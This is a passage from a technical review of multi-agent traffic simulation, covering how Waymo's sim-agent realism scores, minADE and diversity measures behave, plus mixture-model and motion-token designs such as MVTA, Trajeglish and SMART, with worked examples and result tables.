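Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance in metres between a simulated path and the recorded one. minADE is the smallest ADE among the rollouts, so a model can produce several modes without being penalised for those that did not happen. But minADE hardly depends on how often each mode occurs. If the recorded driver turned first, a model in which 9 of 32 simulated drivers turn first scores about as well as one in which 31 do, as long as each set has one path close to the recording.

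Taking the minimum separately for each road user, as *Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026) does, introduces a further weakness. The best path for the turning driver may come from rollout 5 and the best path for the oncoming car from rollout 20, even if no single rollout contains a sensible combination of the two. Waymo reports minADE but leaves it out of the realism score. In the 2023 results, models with a lower minADE tended to have higher realism scores, but the two rankings differed.

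A second approach pools the values from all scenes and compares the simulated distribution with the recorded one. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for speed, angular speed and distance to the nearest road user. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two and is 0 when they are identical.

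A dataset-level distance can be 0 even when the behaviour in each scene is wrong. For example, if 90% of drivers wait at one junction and 10% wait at another with the same amount of traffic, a simulator in which half the drivers wait at each junction has the correct overall share. Log replay has a distance of exactly 0 on all three features because it reproduces the dataset, but it cannot react to the test vehicle. Montali and colleagues found dataset-level comparisons not very sensitive in their own experiments, which is one reason WOSAC scores each scene separately.

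Hwang and colleagues propose a measure that does without the recording. Cross-Pair Diversity (CPD) is the average distance between rollouts of the same scene. For each pair of rollouts, the calculation is as follows:

1. Take the distance between the two positions of each road user at each step, and square it.
2. Average these squares over all steps and all road users of one type, separately for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.
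3. Divide each average by the square of a fixed typical distance for that type, so that fast-moving cars do not drown out pedestrians.
4. Add the results for the three types and take the square root.

The CPD is the average over all pairs of rollouts (496 pairs for 32 rollouts) and over all scenes. Identical rollouts have a CPD of 0.

CPD measures how spread out the rollouts are, so it cannot show whether they fall into several modes. For one car at one moment, ignoring the scaling, two independently drawn rollouts are 10 metres apart on average if half the rollouts have the car waiting and half have it 20 metres further on. The average is also 10 metres if the car is equally likely to be anywhere along a 30-metre stretch, including places where no driver would stop. A higher value is not always better. If 95% of real drivers wait, a simulator in which half go has far too much spread. Repeated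 drives through the same scene, such as those Kim and colleagues collected, could supply a target for CPD, but the dataset behind WOSAC has no repeated drives.

Errors also raise CPD, because the distances between rollouts grow if simulated cars drift in different directions. One version of Hwang and colleagues' model, which let cars and bicycles slide sideways, had the highest CPD and the lowest score for realistic motion. They therefore compare CPD only between models with similar realism scores. They also add a validity-gated version, V-CPD, which counts a vehicle's contribution as zero if the vehicle collides or moves on or off the road during a rollout. The divisors stay the same, so these faults can only lower the result. In their tests, most of the spread they added on purpose remained under V-CPD.

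V-CPD still misses some errors, such as a car stopping for no reason in its own lane. It can also discard real behaviour. A driver who hesitates halfway through a left turn no longer counts as variety if another simulated car hits them, although this is the encounter most important to include in a safety test.

None of these measures identifies modes directly. Hwang and colleagues come closer by sorting the test vehicle's path in each of 64 rollouts into categories, such as going straight or making a U-turn, and calculating the entropy of the categories. The entropy is 0 if every rollout contains the same manoeuvre. These categories would separate a turn from a U-turn, but not turning before an oncoming car from turning after it.

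### Modes that nobody recorded

Hwang and colleagues mainly object that the realism score rewards spread around the recorded path but gives no credit for a plausible mode missing from the recording. This is true in a single scene. If the recorded driver waited, rollouts in which the driver turns first lower the likelihood, however realistic they are.

The usual reply is that the losses balance out over many scenes, because other recordings will show drivers who turned first. Whether they do depends on how the scenes are averaged. Take a simplified score in which each scene has a single outcome, and its likelihood is the probability that the model gave to this outcome. With the left-turn shares of 70%, 27% and 3%, two models compare as follows:

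| Model | Plain average of the likelihoods | Average of the logarithms, converted back |
|---|---|---|
| Correct shares (70%, 27%, 3%) | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Every driver waits | 0.70 | 0.18 |

The logarithmic average favours the model with the correct shares, because it heavily penalises a model whenever something happens that the model treated as impossible. (The 0.18 assumes the extra count of 0.1 per bin; without it, the value would be 0.) The plain average favours the model with only one mode, because that model is right in 70% of scenes and gains more from them than it loses in the rest.

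WOSAC uses both logarithmic and plain averages. Montali and colleagues start from a formula that averages logarithms over all scenes, but their final score averages logarithms only over the steps within each scene and then takes a plain average over scenes. A driver decides whether to wait or go about once per scene, so the plain average matters more for such decisions. A model could therefore raise its score by dropping less common modes, as long as it keeps enough small variation around the main one to fill the neighbouring histogram bins.

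It is hard to say how strong this effect is in the real score. The real features have many bins, and a single path repeated 32 times misses the recorded value at many steps, which is probably why sampling scored better in the Wayformer experiment. Still, the calculation fits Hwang and colleagues' results, in which every version of one model that other groups had trained further gained realism and lost spread.

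### Errors in the recordings

The recordings also contain mistakes. Cornelisse drew 5,000 scenes at random from the training data and found a collision in 4.2% of the recorded tracks and a road departure in 16.3%. Since the data come from ordinary driving, Cornelisse thinks the collisions are almost certainly labelling errors, such as boxes that overlap because a sensor mismeasured a car's size.

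Cornelisse then scored a policy that repeats the recorded paths exactly but has all its collision and road-departure flags set to "no". It scored only 0.72, which would put it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. On a cleaned set of scenes with no collisions or road departures, an exact copy scored 0.820 and random movement 0.454. So an apparently flawless human driver would rank near the bottom, mainly because it does not reproduce errors in the data.

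Other counts suggest that the size of the problem depends on how it is measured. Wang, Xiang and colleagues looked only at moving road users and found collisions for 0.56% of them and road departures for 1.59%, but 5.2% of scenes contained at least one collision and 14.4% at least one road departure. Wang, Wang and colleagues reviewed scenes by hand and found false road departures in about 6% of them. They also note that some maps leave out car parks, so a driver who turns into one appears to leave the road.

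In one of the paper's scenes, the recorded car touches the road edge only because of sensor noise. A model that left the road in 6.7% of its rollouts scored 0.700 there, while a safer version that did so in 0.5% scored 0.550. But safer rollouts can score higher overall. When the researchers generated extra rollouts and kept the safest, the rate of road departures fell from 15.3% to 5.2%, and the realism score rose from 0.724 to 0.758. Most recordings contain no such errors, so a model that drives off the road without cause loses more than it gains from matching the false events.

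Cornelisse is mainly interested in judging driving policies, for which never making a mistake is an advantage. Sim agents serve a different purpose. Montali and colleagues argue that distracted drivers and near-misses are part of real traffic, and that a simulation without any collisions would lack the rare events a safety test needs. By that standard, a traffic model that makes no errors should lose points. But the recordings contain few real errors and many false ones, so the score is of little use for learning how often people make mistakes.

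Cornelisse also objects that the score records only whether a collision happened in a rollout. Adding one collision to each of the 32 rollouts cut the score from 0.82 to 0.57, while adding collisions at every step of a single rollout barely changed it. Cornelisse's other objection is that pooling the steps, which gives the flexibility Montali and colleagues wanted, makes the score ignore timing, although timing often decides whether two road users meet at all.

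Recordings can also mislead because they are incomplete. Wang, Xiang and colleagues describe a scene in which the car ahead slows down, probably for something outside the recording vehicle's view, and disappears from the data after about four seconds. One model imitated the braking, stopped in the middle of an empty road and scored 0.6120. The researchers' own method, CRAFT, which steers the model away from abnormal behaviour, kept the car moving and scored 0.5103.

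The CRAFT paper attributes the method's lower realism score over the whole test, 0.7189 against 0.7647, to a trade-off between copying recordings and behaving sensibly. But its results also suggest that the rollouts became less varied. Before CRAFT, the average distance from the recording was 3.88 metres across all rollouts and 1.99 metres for the closest one (minADE). With CRAFT, the average was 3.55 metres and minADE was 3.34 metres. The closest rollout was then hardly closer than the average one, so the rollouts were probably nearly alike. CRAFT reduced collisions, but it seems to have removed most of the variety, and the lower realism score may be partly a fair penalty for this.

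### A crowded leaderboard

Hwang and colleagues list the test scores of the main models under the 2025 rules. In the table, motion tokens are short movements that a model picks from a fixed list and joins into a path, and a mixture model combines several simpler probability distributions. Denoising and flow matching both turn random noise into movements step by step.

| Model | Approach | Realism score | minADE |
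|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-ERD | Flow matching, further trained in closed loop | 0.7878 | 1.27 m |
| DecompGAIL | SMART, further trained | 0.7864 | 1.42 m |
| SMART-R1 | SMART, further trained | 0.7858 | 1.29 m |
| RLFTSim | SMART, further trained | 0.7857 | 1.33 m |
| TrajTok | Motion tokens | 0.7852 | 1.32 m |
| RoaD | SMART, further trained | 0.7847 | 1.30 m |
| CAT-K | SMART, further trained | 0.7846 | 1.31 m |
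| Flow-ERD before further training | Flow matching | 0.7845 | 1.34 m |
| MDG | Denoising | 0.7844 | 1.31 m |
| UniMM | Mixture model | 0.7829 | 1.29 m |
| SMART | Motion tokens | 0.7814 | 1.39 m |

The first- and last-placed models differ by 0.0064 in realism score, about a seventh of what Wayformer gained from sampling in 2023, though on a different scale. Models that represent variety in very different ways get almost the same score. They may all capture human behaviour about equally well, or the score may be unable to distinguish them. CPD is evidence for the second explanation, because it varies between these models by a much larger proportion than the realism score does. The second-placed model also has the worst minADE in the table, so even measures based on the same recordings rank the models differently.

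The score does separate models that differ widely. Under the 2024 rules, *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for SUMO, whose cars follow fixed rules, while Wang, Wang and colleagues list learned models of that year at about 0.74 to 0.76. But a higher score does not always mean safer driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), SMART scored 0.755 after further training, and a model that learned mostly by driving among copies of itself scored 0.725, but SMART collided more often and completed fewer of its drives.

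Some researchers now train models directly on the score. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, used it as the reward for SMART-R1, which ranked first when they submitted it. They also penalised the model for straying too far from its earlier behaviour, and finished with another round of training on recordings. Even so, once a model is trained on the score, a small gain is weaker evidence that its traffic has become more realistic, because the model may simply have adapted to the weights, histogram bins and labelling errors.

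According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open to new entries. Montali and colleagues had planned for entrants to submit software instead of finished rollouts, so that Waymo could run sim agents alongside driving software they had not encountered before. Under the current rules, entrants still submit only rollouts.

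## Mixtures of possible trajectories

A learned model can keep waiting and turning apart by using a mixture model. The simpler distributions that it combines are its components, and each has its own weight. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, call mixtures a de facto standard in motion forecasting, the task of predicting where road users will go. The formula is

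p(Y | X) = Σₖ q(k | X) × m(Y | k, X)

Here X is the map and the past movement of all road users, and Y is one road user's trajectory over the next few seconds. The weight q(k | X) is the probability of component k given X, and m(Y | k, X) is the distribution of trajectories within that component.

For the left turn, a mixture could have three components, described here by how far the car has moved along its turning path after three seconds:

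| Component | Weight | Centre |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0.70 | 0 m |
| Turns first | 0.27 | 20 m |
| Starts to turn, then stops | 0.03 | 5 m |

Suppose each component is a bell curve around its centre with a standard deviation of 2 metres. The simulator picks a component at random according to the weights, then draws a trajectory from it. Out of 100 simulated drivers, about 70 wait and 27 cross. A model with a single bell curve would instead centre that curve on the average, 5.55 metres.

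*MultiPath* (Chai, Sapp and colleagues, 2019) uses the weights in the formula to represent intent uncertainty, which is about what a driver will do, such as wait or go. It uses the bell curves to represent control uncertainty, which is about exactly how the driver will do it. Each component has one bell curve per time step and a single weight for all steps.

Within a component, the position at each step is independent of the others, so drawing each one separately would make a car jump back and forth. A simulator can follow the centres of the bell curves instead, and all the variety then comes from the choice of component.

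### Training on one recording per scene

Developers fit a mixture by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network until the recorded trajectories are as probable as possible under the formula. A recording does not show which component it belongs to, but the formula gives a probability for each one, called the posterior:

r(k) = q(k | X) m(Y | k, X) / Σⱼ q(j | X) m(Y | j, X)

If a recorded driver has moved 4 metres after three seconds, the curve for waiting is at 0.135 of its peak, the curve for stopping halfway is at 0.88 of its peak, and the curve for turning first is practically zero. Multiplying these values by the weights gives 0.70 × 0.135 = 0.095 for waiting and 0.03 × 0.88 = 0.026 for stopping halfway, so the posterior is 78% for waiting and 22% for stopping halfway. Although 4 metres is much closer to the centre for stopping halfway, waiting is so common that a waiting driver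 who is unusually impatient is the more likely explanation.

The classical method, expectation-maximisation, alternates between computing these posteriors for all recordings and moving each component towards the recordings in proportion to its share of each. Wu and colleagues point out that this is impractical on a large dataset. Maximising the likelihood directly by gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, often makes the components collapse into near-identical copies. Components that start out alike receive similar shares of every recording and move in the same direction.

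Most forecasting models avoid both problems with a shortcut called winner-takes-all training. For each recording, it works as follows:

1. Find the component whose trajectory is closest to the recorded one. This is the winner, k*.
2. Adjust only the winner's trajectory to bring it closer to the recording.
3. Adjust the weights so that the winner becomes more probable in scenes like this one.

Training minimises −log q(k* | X) − log m(Y | k*, X). The first term trains a classifier, which learns how often each component wins, and the second trains the winning component's trajectory. For the driver who moved 4 metres, training assigns the whole recording to the "stops halfway" component, although that component's posterior probability is only 22%.

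If each behaviour has its own component, the weights should approach the true shares of 70%, 27% and 3%. But the training method does not guarantee that each behaviour gets its own component. Wu and colleagues show that the best trajectory for a component is the average of the recordings assigned to it, as in k-means, a standard algorithm for sorting data into groups. Both methods minimise the squared distance between the data and the nearest centre, so splitting a common behaviour between several components can reduce the error more than giving a rare behaviour its own.

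Suppose that, of 100 recorded drivers, 70 stay at 0 metres, three hesitate and stop at 5 metres, and 27 turn first, the slower ones reaching 17 metres and the faster ones 23 metres. The model has three components and a fixed spread. If one component covers the hesitant drivers, a single component must cover all 27 turning drivers, and the total squared error is 27 × 3² = 243. If two components cover the turning drivers, the hesitant drivers are grouped with those who wait, and the error is only about 72. Training therefore favours a model that has a "slow turn" and a "fast turn" but no driver who stops in the lane. Its simulated waiting drivers creep forward by 0.2 metres, the average of their group. A model can have as many components as there are modes and still miss the mode that causes most of the failures.

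The training data can distort the weights too. Chai and colleagues found that most recorded vehicles were parked or driving straight at a constant speed, so they capped each kind of movement at 5% of the training set. The cap helps a forecasting model learn turns, but it changes the share of each movement in the classifier's training data. If a cap removed half of the waiting drivers from the left-turn recordings, the model would learn a 54% probability of waiting instead of 70%.

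### Many components for one behaviour

Models such as Wayformer have 64 components, far more than the things a driver is likely to do in a given scene. Wu and colleagues illustrate the effect of having too many components with points drawn from three clusters. Direct maximum likelihood training made the components collapse. Winner-takes-all training covered all three clusters but split some of them among several components, and the three components with the highest weights missed the largest cluster.

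If the 70% of road users who wait are split equally among 35 components, each component has a weight of 2%, and the most probable single component could be a turn even though waiting is more common. Similarly, the most likely movement need not belong to the most common mode.

Wu and colleagues measured the consequences for Wayformer on nuScenes by reducing its 64 trajectories to five. When they kept the five with the highest weights, the closest one was 3.30 metres from the recording on average. When they instead merged neighbouring trajectories into five groups, the distance fell to 1.44 metres. They also retrained only the weights, using the posterior in place of a single winner, which reduced the distance for the top five to 2.42 metres. On Waymo's data, retraining the weights reduced the distance less, from 4.14 to 3.80 metres, and more of the forecasts missed the recorded endpoint.

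Splitting matters when a simulator draws only from the few most probable components. It does much less harm when the simulator draws from all 64, because the 35 small weights still add up to 70%.

### Closest prediction or closest anchor

In an anchor-free model, the winner in step 1 is the component whose predicted trajectory is closest to the recording. In an anchor-based model, each component has a fixed reference trajectory, its anchor, and the winner is the component whose anchor is closest to the recording. Chai and colleagues obtained their anchors by running k-means on the recorded trajectories before training. Their network predicts each anchor's weight and an offset that adapts the anchor to the road and traffic in the scene.

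An anchor-free model can place its components wherever the scene requires, but some may never be used. A component that starts far from every recording is never the closest to one, so training never adjusts its trajectory. Chai and colleagues demonstrated this on an artificial junction where 30% of drivers took the left road, 50% the middle and 20% the right. An anchor-free model with five components ended up with only one or two active components in five trials with four learning rates. Their own model, with three anchors, recovered the correct shares. The test favoured anchors, since the researchers had calculated them from the same paths and knew that there were three roads. Anchors helped less on about 200 hours of real driving, where the closest of the five most likely paths was 0.63 metres from the recording with anchors and 0.70 metres without.

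Anchor-free components are also hard to rank. Their trajectories move during training and differ from scene to scene, and a slight change can make a different one the best match, so the component that the classifier should pick keeps changing. *UniMM* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) compared anchor-free forecasting models with 3, 6 and 16 components. As components were added, the distance from the recording to the closest path fell from 0.81 to 0.70 to 0.55 metres. But mean average precision, which is higher when a model gives high probability to paths near the recording, also fell, from 0.34 to 0.29 to 0.20. Among the six highest-weighted paths of the 16-component model, the closest was 0.84 metres away, which is worse than with three components, because the model had not given its better paths the highest weights.

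Anchors make ranking easier because the anchor closest to a recording stays the same throughout training. However, they limit which behaviours can have their own component. If k-means groups hesitant drivers with those who wait, later training can't separate them, because recordings of both will always match the "waits" anchor. Chai and colleagues found that k-means produced many near-duplicates of the most common movements on some datasets, so they used evenly spread anchors for those.

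Varadarajan, Hefny and colleagues (2021) argue in *MultiPath++* that most fixed anchors are unsuitable for a given scene, so a model needs many of them and discards most each time. They replaced the anchors with starting points that the network learns during training, and treated the component whose prediction was closest to the actual trajectory as the correct one. *MultiPath++* ranked first on Waymo's motion-forecasting leaderboard in November 2021.

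### Turning forecasting models into sim agents

Two forecasting models were especially important for the first sim agents. One was *Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022), which used the same anchor-free training rule as *MultiPath++*. For each component, it outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve at every time step. The version for public benchmarks had 64 components, which the researchers merged into six for scoring.

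The other was Motion Transformer (MTR), which won Waymo's motion-forecasting challenge in 2022. Its successors won in 2023 and 2024, according to *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI* (2025). MTR starts from a set of "intention goals", which are typical endpoints that k-means finds in the recorded trajectories (*Transfer Learning Study of Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Predictions*, 2024). Each goal stands for one component of the mixture, and the network predicts its probability and refines the path towards it. These goals are the same in every scene, but *Dynamic Intent Queries for Motion Transformer-based Trajectory Prediction* (2025) tested vehicle goals that depend on the scene. It reports gains of 7% and 10% in mean average precision for pedestrians, but their goals had stayed fixed, so this is weak evidence that scene-dependent goals help.

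Forecasting models usually learn in open loop, so they need some adaptation to work as sim agents. Montali and colleagues report that most entrants to the 2023 sim agents competition built on MTR, probably because its code was public and it performed well. The runner-up, MTR+++, added processing steps to MTR's forecasts, including a search for collision-free combinations of paths, and scored 0.4697 (Qian, Xiu and Tian, 2023, *The 2nd Place Solution for 2023 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*).

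The winner, MVTA, changed the training as well. Wang, Zhao and Yi (2023), in *Multiverse Transformer*, kept the mixture of bell curves and gave it 64 components, each tied to a point that k-means had found among recorded positions one second ahead. They made four changes to turn this forecasting model into a sim agent:

- The network predicts one second of movement, but the simulator uses only the first tenth of a second before predicting again. Wang and colleagues say that the longer prediction makes the output more varied and reduces the build-up of errors.
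- Training runs step by step, as a simulation does, and measures the error at every step.
- Training recordings have histories of different lengths, and in simulation the history grows as the rollout proceeds. A standard forecasting model always sees one second.
- At intervals during the rollout, the simulator picks at random from the few most likely trajectories, for example the top three. Picking at every step gave more variety but could make the cars drift or move unrealistically.

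MVTA scored 0.509, compared with 0.365 for Wayformer when it made ten predictions a second with varied futures, so MVTA's changes evidently made frequent replanning much less harmful. It is less clear which change was responsible. Montali and colleagues credit closed-loop training, which they note no other entry used. Lin and colleagues dispute this, arguing that MVTA's training inputs were still recorded states, even though its decoder ran step by step.

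Sampling only from the few trajectories with the highest weights can remove rare behaviour. A trajectory in which the driver stops halfway has a weight of 3% at most, and if several of the 64 components describe waiting, the top three may all be versions of waiting.

MVTE, an enhanced entry, got more variety from three variants of MVTA with larger internal layers. The simulator picked one at random for each rollout. The score rose from 0.5091 to 0.5168. The average distance from the recording barely changed, from 3.94 to 3.87 metres, but the closest rollout's distance fell from 1.87 to 1.68 metres, which suggests that the rollouts were more varied. The larger networks could explain part of the gain. Some of the added variety may also reflect disagreement between the models (epistemic uncertainty) rather than real differences in behaviour.

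### How many components help

Competition entries differ in too many ways to show the effect of the number of components. Lin and colleagues varied this number separately, in models with about 4 million parameters. They trained the models on 20% of Waymo's training scenes and computed the realism score under the 2024 rules on 150 validation scenes. Every half second, the simulator drew a new component for each road user according to the weights and followed that component's centre.

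The score rose from 0.7081 with one component to 0.7404 with six, under otherwise equal settings. Both models were anchor-free and predicted half a second ahead. Because the simulator always followed the centre, the one-component model had nothing to draw at random, and its 32 rollouts of a scene would all be the same. The gain of 0.032 therefore measures the change from identical rollouts to varied ones, as in the Wayformer experiment, and part of it may again come from filling more histogram bins.

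The simulator draws one of six components 16 times over eight seconds, which gives 6¹⁶, or about 2.8 trillion, possible sequences for a single driver. A driver can therefore stop halfway even if no component represents that behaviour, as in the two-draw version of the left turn.

Lin and colleagues then compared larger numbers of components and varied the prediction horizon, which is how far ahead each predicted trajectory reaches. The simulator still used only the first half second of each prediction. In this comparison, all models were trained on recorded states.

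| Type | Components | 0.5 s horizon | 2 s | 4 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor-free | 3 | 0.7071 | 0.7388 | 0.7382 | 0.7355 |
| Anchor-free | 6 | 0.6948 | 0.7385 | 0.7409 | 0.7347 |
| Anchor-free | 16 | 0.6269 | 0.7266 | 0.7343 | 0.7361 |
| Anchor-based | 64 | 0.7097 | 0.7431 | 0.7388 | 0.7364 |
| Anchor-based | 512 | 0.7318 | 0.7512 | 0.7481 | 0.7460 |
| Anchor-based | 2,048 | 0.7361 | 0.7537 | 0.7570 | 0.7489 |

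Anchor-free models scored best with six components. The lead over three components is only 0.002, which could be chance with 150 scenes, but the score drops sharply at 16 when the horizon is short. The cause appears to be ranking. At a two-second horizon, going from 3 to 16 components raised the score for speed and acceleration from 0.410 to 0.435 but lowered the score for interactions with other road users from 0.797 to 0.769. The larger model could reproduce individual movements more closely but more often chose one that did not fit the surrounding traffic.

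Anchor-based models improved with each increase in the number of components, up to 2,048, the most the researchers tried. Using this many is practical because the network only scores the anchors and then computes a detailed trajectory for the one the simulator draws. Going from 64 to 2,048 anchors added less than 1% to the computation. An anchor-free network has to compute a trajectory for every component, and one with 64 components ran out of memory during training.

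Extending the horizon from half a second to two seconds raised every model's score by between 0.018 and 0.100. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the extra information in a longer recorded path. Scores mostly fell beyond two to four seconds, and they suggest that training then concentrates on movements far in the future that the simulator never uses. The best horizon was longer for models with more components.

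The number of components mattered less once the researchers improved the training and used the full dataset. On the test set, an anchor-free model with six components then scored 0.7628 and an anchor-based one with 2,048 scored 0.7684. Motion tokens are a special case of the anchor-based design, in which each anchor is itself the movement and the network adds no offset.

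## Discrete motion tokens

A model built on motion tokens represents a trajectory as a sequence of entries from a fixed vocabulary of short movements. Language models learn by predicting the next token in a text, so developers can use the same kind of network and training for traffic. *Trajeglish* (Philion, Peng and Fidler, 2023) did this for whole traffic scenes. Seven of the eleven leading models that Hwang and colleagues list now use motion tokens.

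### Choosing the movements

In Trajeglish, a token describes a tenth of a second of movement with three numbers: how far the road user moves forwards, how far it moves sideways and how much its heading changes. All three are relative to its position and heading at the start of that interval, so the same token describes the same movement on any road.

Philion and colleagues choose the tokens with a procedure they call k-disks:

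1. Collect a large number of tenth-of-a-second movements from the recordings.
2. Pick one of them at random and add it to the vocabulary.
3. Discard every collected movement that lies within 3.5 centimetres of the one just picked.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary has 384 tokens.

Without step 3, random picking would return mostly near-copies of the most common movements, such as standing still. The procedure measures the distance between two movements by applying both to the same rectangular box and averaging the distances between matching corners. This measure captures differences in heading as well as position. For a car 4.8 metres long and 2 metres wide, a one-degree difference in heading shifts each corner by about 4.5 centimetres.

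Philion and colleagues compared k-disks with three other ways of building a vocabulary. The table gives the average distance, in centimetres, between the corners of the recorded boxes and the corners of the boxes rebuilt from tokens.

| Method | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 384 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-disks | 2.66 | 1.46 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| k-means | 14.49 | 8.17 | 6.13 | 5.65 |
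| Grid over position | 9.35 | 8.71 | 5.93 | 4.74 |
| Grid over position and heading | 20.50 | 16.84 | 14.09 | 12.59 |

The grids do badly because they spread tokens evenly, even over movements that rarely occur. The k-means version grouped movements by position but not heading, so its poor result is weak evidence about clustering in general. With 384 tokens from k-disks, the error is small enough that rounding the recorded paths creates no extra collisions between them.

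### Turning a path into tokens

To translate a recorded trajectory, the tokeniser works through it one step at a time:

aₜ = the token i for which d(vᵢ, sₜ as seen from ŝₜ₋₁) is smallest

ŝₜ = ŝₜ₋₁ moved by token aₜ

Here sₜ is the recorded state (position and heading) at step t, vᵢ is the movement of token i, d is the corner distance, and ŝₜ is the state rebuilt from the tokens so far. Each match starts from the rebuilt state, even though the recorded one is available.

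In an invented example, each step lasts half a second and there are only four tokens: stay, move 10 centimetres, move 20 centimetres, and move 20 centimetres while turning 2 degrees left. A driver who wants to turn left creeps straight towards the line at 14 centimetres per step.

| Step | Recorded position | Rebuilt position before the step | Distance to cover | Chosen token | Rebuilt position after the step |
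|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 cm | 0 cm | 14 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 2 | 28 cm | 10 cm | 18 cm | 20 cm | 30 cm |
| 3 | 42 cm | 30 cm | 12 cm | 10 cm | 40 cm |
| 4 | 56 cm | 40 cm | 16 cm | 20 cm | 60 cm |
| 5 | 70 cm | 60 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm | 70 cm |

At step 2, the straight 20-centimetre token puts the corners 2 centimetres from their recorded positions. The turning token covers the same distance but puts them about 9 centimetres away on average, so the tokeniser picks the straight one.

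The rebuilt car is never more than 4 centimetres from the recorded one, because each match corrects the previous error. If every match started from the recorded position, the distance to cover would always be 14 centimetres and the nearest token would always be the 10-centimetre one. The rebuilt car would fall 4 centimetres further behind at each step, and after eight seconds it would be 64 centimetres behind on a journey of 2.24 metres.

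### Predicting the next token

Trajeglish uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, which predicts each entry in a sequence from all the earlier ones. One part processes the map and the road users' starting states, and a second part uses the tokens so far to score every token in the vocabulary. The model selects tokens for one road user at a time, so a later road user's token can depend on those already selected for others in the same tenth of a second.

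A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. For the creeping driver, the network might produce the following:

| Next token | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2.0 | 45.5% |
| Move 10 cm | 1.0 | 16.7% |
| Move 20 cm | 0.5 | 10.2% |
| Move 20 cm, turning 2° left | 1.5 | 27.6% |

The network is trained to predict each next token in recorded sequences. Training reduces the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token. If the recorded driver moved 10 centimetres, the loss is −ln 0.167, or about 1.79, and training adjusts the network to give this token a higher score in similar situations and the others lower ones. Over many recordings, the loss is smallest when the probabilities equal the shares in the data, so if 46 of 100 drivers in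 indistinguishable situations stayed put, the best probability for "stay" is 46%.

However, behaviours need to be as common in the training data as they are in real traffic. *Apollo World* describes how Baidu trains its model on about 504 million recorded frames selected for their interactions and 712 million ordinary ones, showing it interactions and less common behaviour more often than they occur in reality. Like the cap on common movements in MultiPath, this oversampling helps the model learn rare actions but makes it overestimate their frequency unless a later step corrects for it.

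The output is a categorical distribution, a list of probabilities that add up to 1. The example has two peaks, one at staying and one at turning, with less likely movements between them. The method did not have to specify the number of peaks in advance. A mixture of six bell curves has only six shapes to cover all the driver's options, while a distribution over 384 tokens can have a peak at any of them. Philion and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether a mixture of bell curves is flexible enough to describe a road user's next state. Since tokens can reproduce every recording in Waymo's dataset almost exactly, the model only has to learn the probabilities.

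Models that use motion tokens need a lot of training data. Waymo's recordings give about 1.5 billion tokens, 1.1 billion of them from moving road users. The books used to train OpenAI's first GPT model contained a similar number, about a billion words and word fragments. Philion and colleagues found that a network with 35 million parameters did no better than one with 15 million until the training data exceeded about 0.5 billion tokens, and they concluded that data was the main constraint. A larger vocabulary needs even more data, because more of its tokens seldom appear in the recordings.

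### Manoeuvres take many tokens

A single token can separate staying from going for the creeping driver, who is moving slowly, but not for a driver at higher speeds. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its driver either brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, or accelerates gently, at 2. After a tenth of a second, the two possible positions are 4 centimetres apart, little more than the spacing between tokens. They are a metre apart after half a second and about 31 metres apart after three seconds, by which time the braking car has stopped.

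The first token therefore barely predicts whether the driver will yield. As in the two-draw left turn, the modes appear only as the draws accumulate. Once the car has slowed a little, braking tokens become more probable, and the small initial difference grows into a manoeuvre. The network needs enough history for this to work. Philion and colleagues found that predictions for vehicles kept improving substantially with up to two seconds of history, twice as much as most forecasting benchmarks supply. For pedestrians and cyclists, the improvement levelled off much sooner.

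When a model builds modes from many draws, small errors in the probabilities multiply. Suppose that 70% of drivers at the line wait throughout the next three seconds. With tenth-of-a-second tokens, the model makes 30 draws in that time, so the probability of waiting must be about 98.8% at each draw (0.988³⁰ ≈ 0.70). If the model assigns 98% instead, only 55% of simulated drivers wait. This error adds only about 0.002 per draw to the training loss, so a model can be excellent at predicting the next token and still get the shares of waiting and turning badly wrong.

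Longer tokens reduce the number of draws. With half-second tokens, the same driver makes six, each with a 94.2% probability of holding back. An error of 0.8 percentage points in that probability would lower the share who wait to 66%, compared with 55% for tenth-second tokens. But a car can do many more things in half a second than in a tenth, so a vocabulary of the same size represents them less precisely. Rahmani and colleagues describe this trade-off between precise tokens and manageable sequences as the central tension in token-based simulation.

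### Half-second tokens

Trajeglish scored 0.5339 on WOSAC under the original rules, ahead of MVTE, the best mixture model in the 2023 competition, which scored 0.5168. Its interaction score was 9.9% higher than the best earlier model's, but its score for realistic motion was lower than MVTE's. Its overall lead almost disappeared when Waymo corrected its collision and road-departure checks in December 2023, which changed the scores to 0.6451 for Trajeglish and 0.6448 for MVTE.

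The next model, *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), lengthened the token to half a second, so a rollout takes 16 draws per road user instead of 80. It also used k-disks, but gave vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians separate vocabularies of 1,024 tokens each. SMART scored 0.6587 under the corrected 2023 rules. Under the 2024 rules it scored 0.7591, clearly ahead of MVTE's 0.7302, and a version with 101 million parameters instead of 7 million, and 2,048 tokens per type, reached 0.7614.

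The longer token is one of several changes that could explain SMART's gain over Trajeglish. SMART also has a different network design, cuts the map into tokens of at most five metres, and learns to predict which piece of road comes next. Wu and colleagues list token length and vocabulary size among the settings they had not yet tested. SMART's closest rollout was farther from the recording than Trajeglish's, averaging 1.75 metres against 1.57 metres under the 2023 rules.

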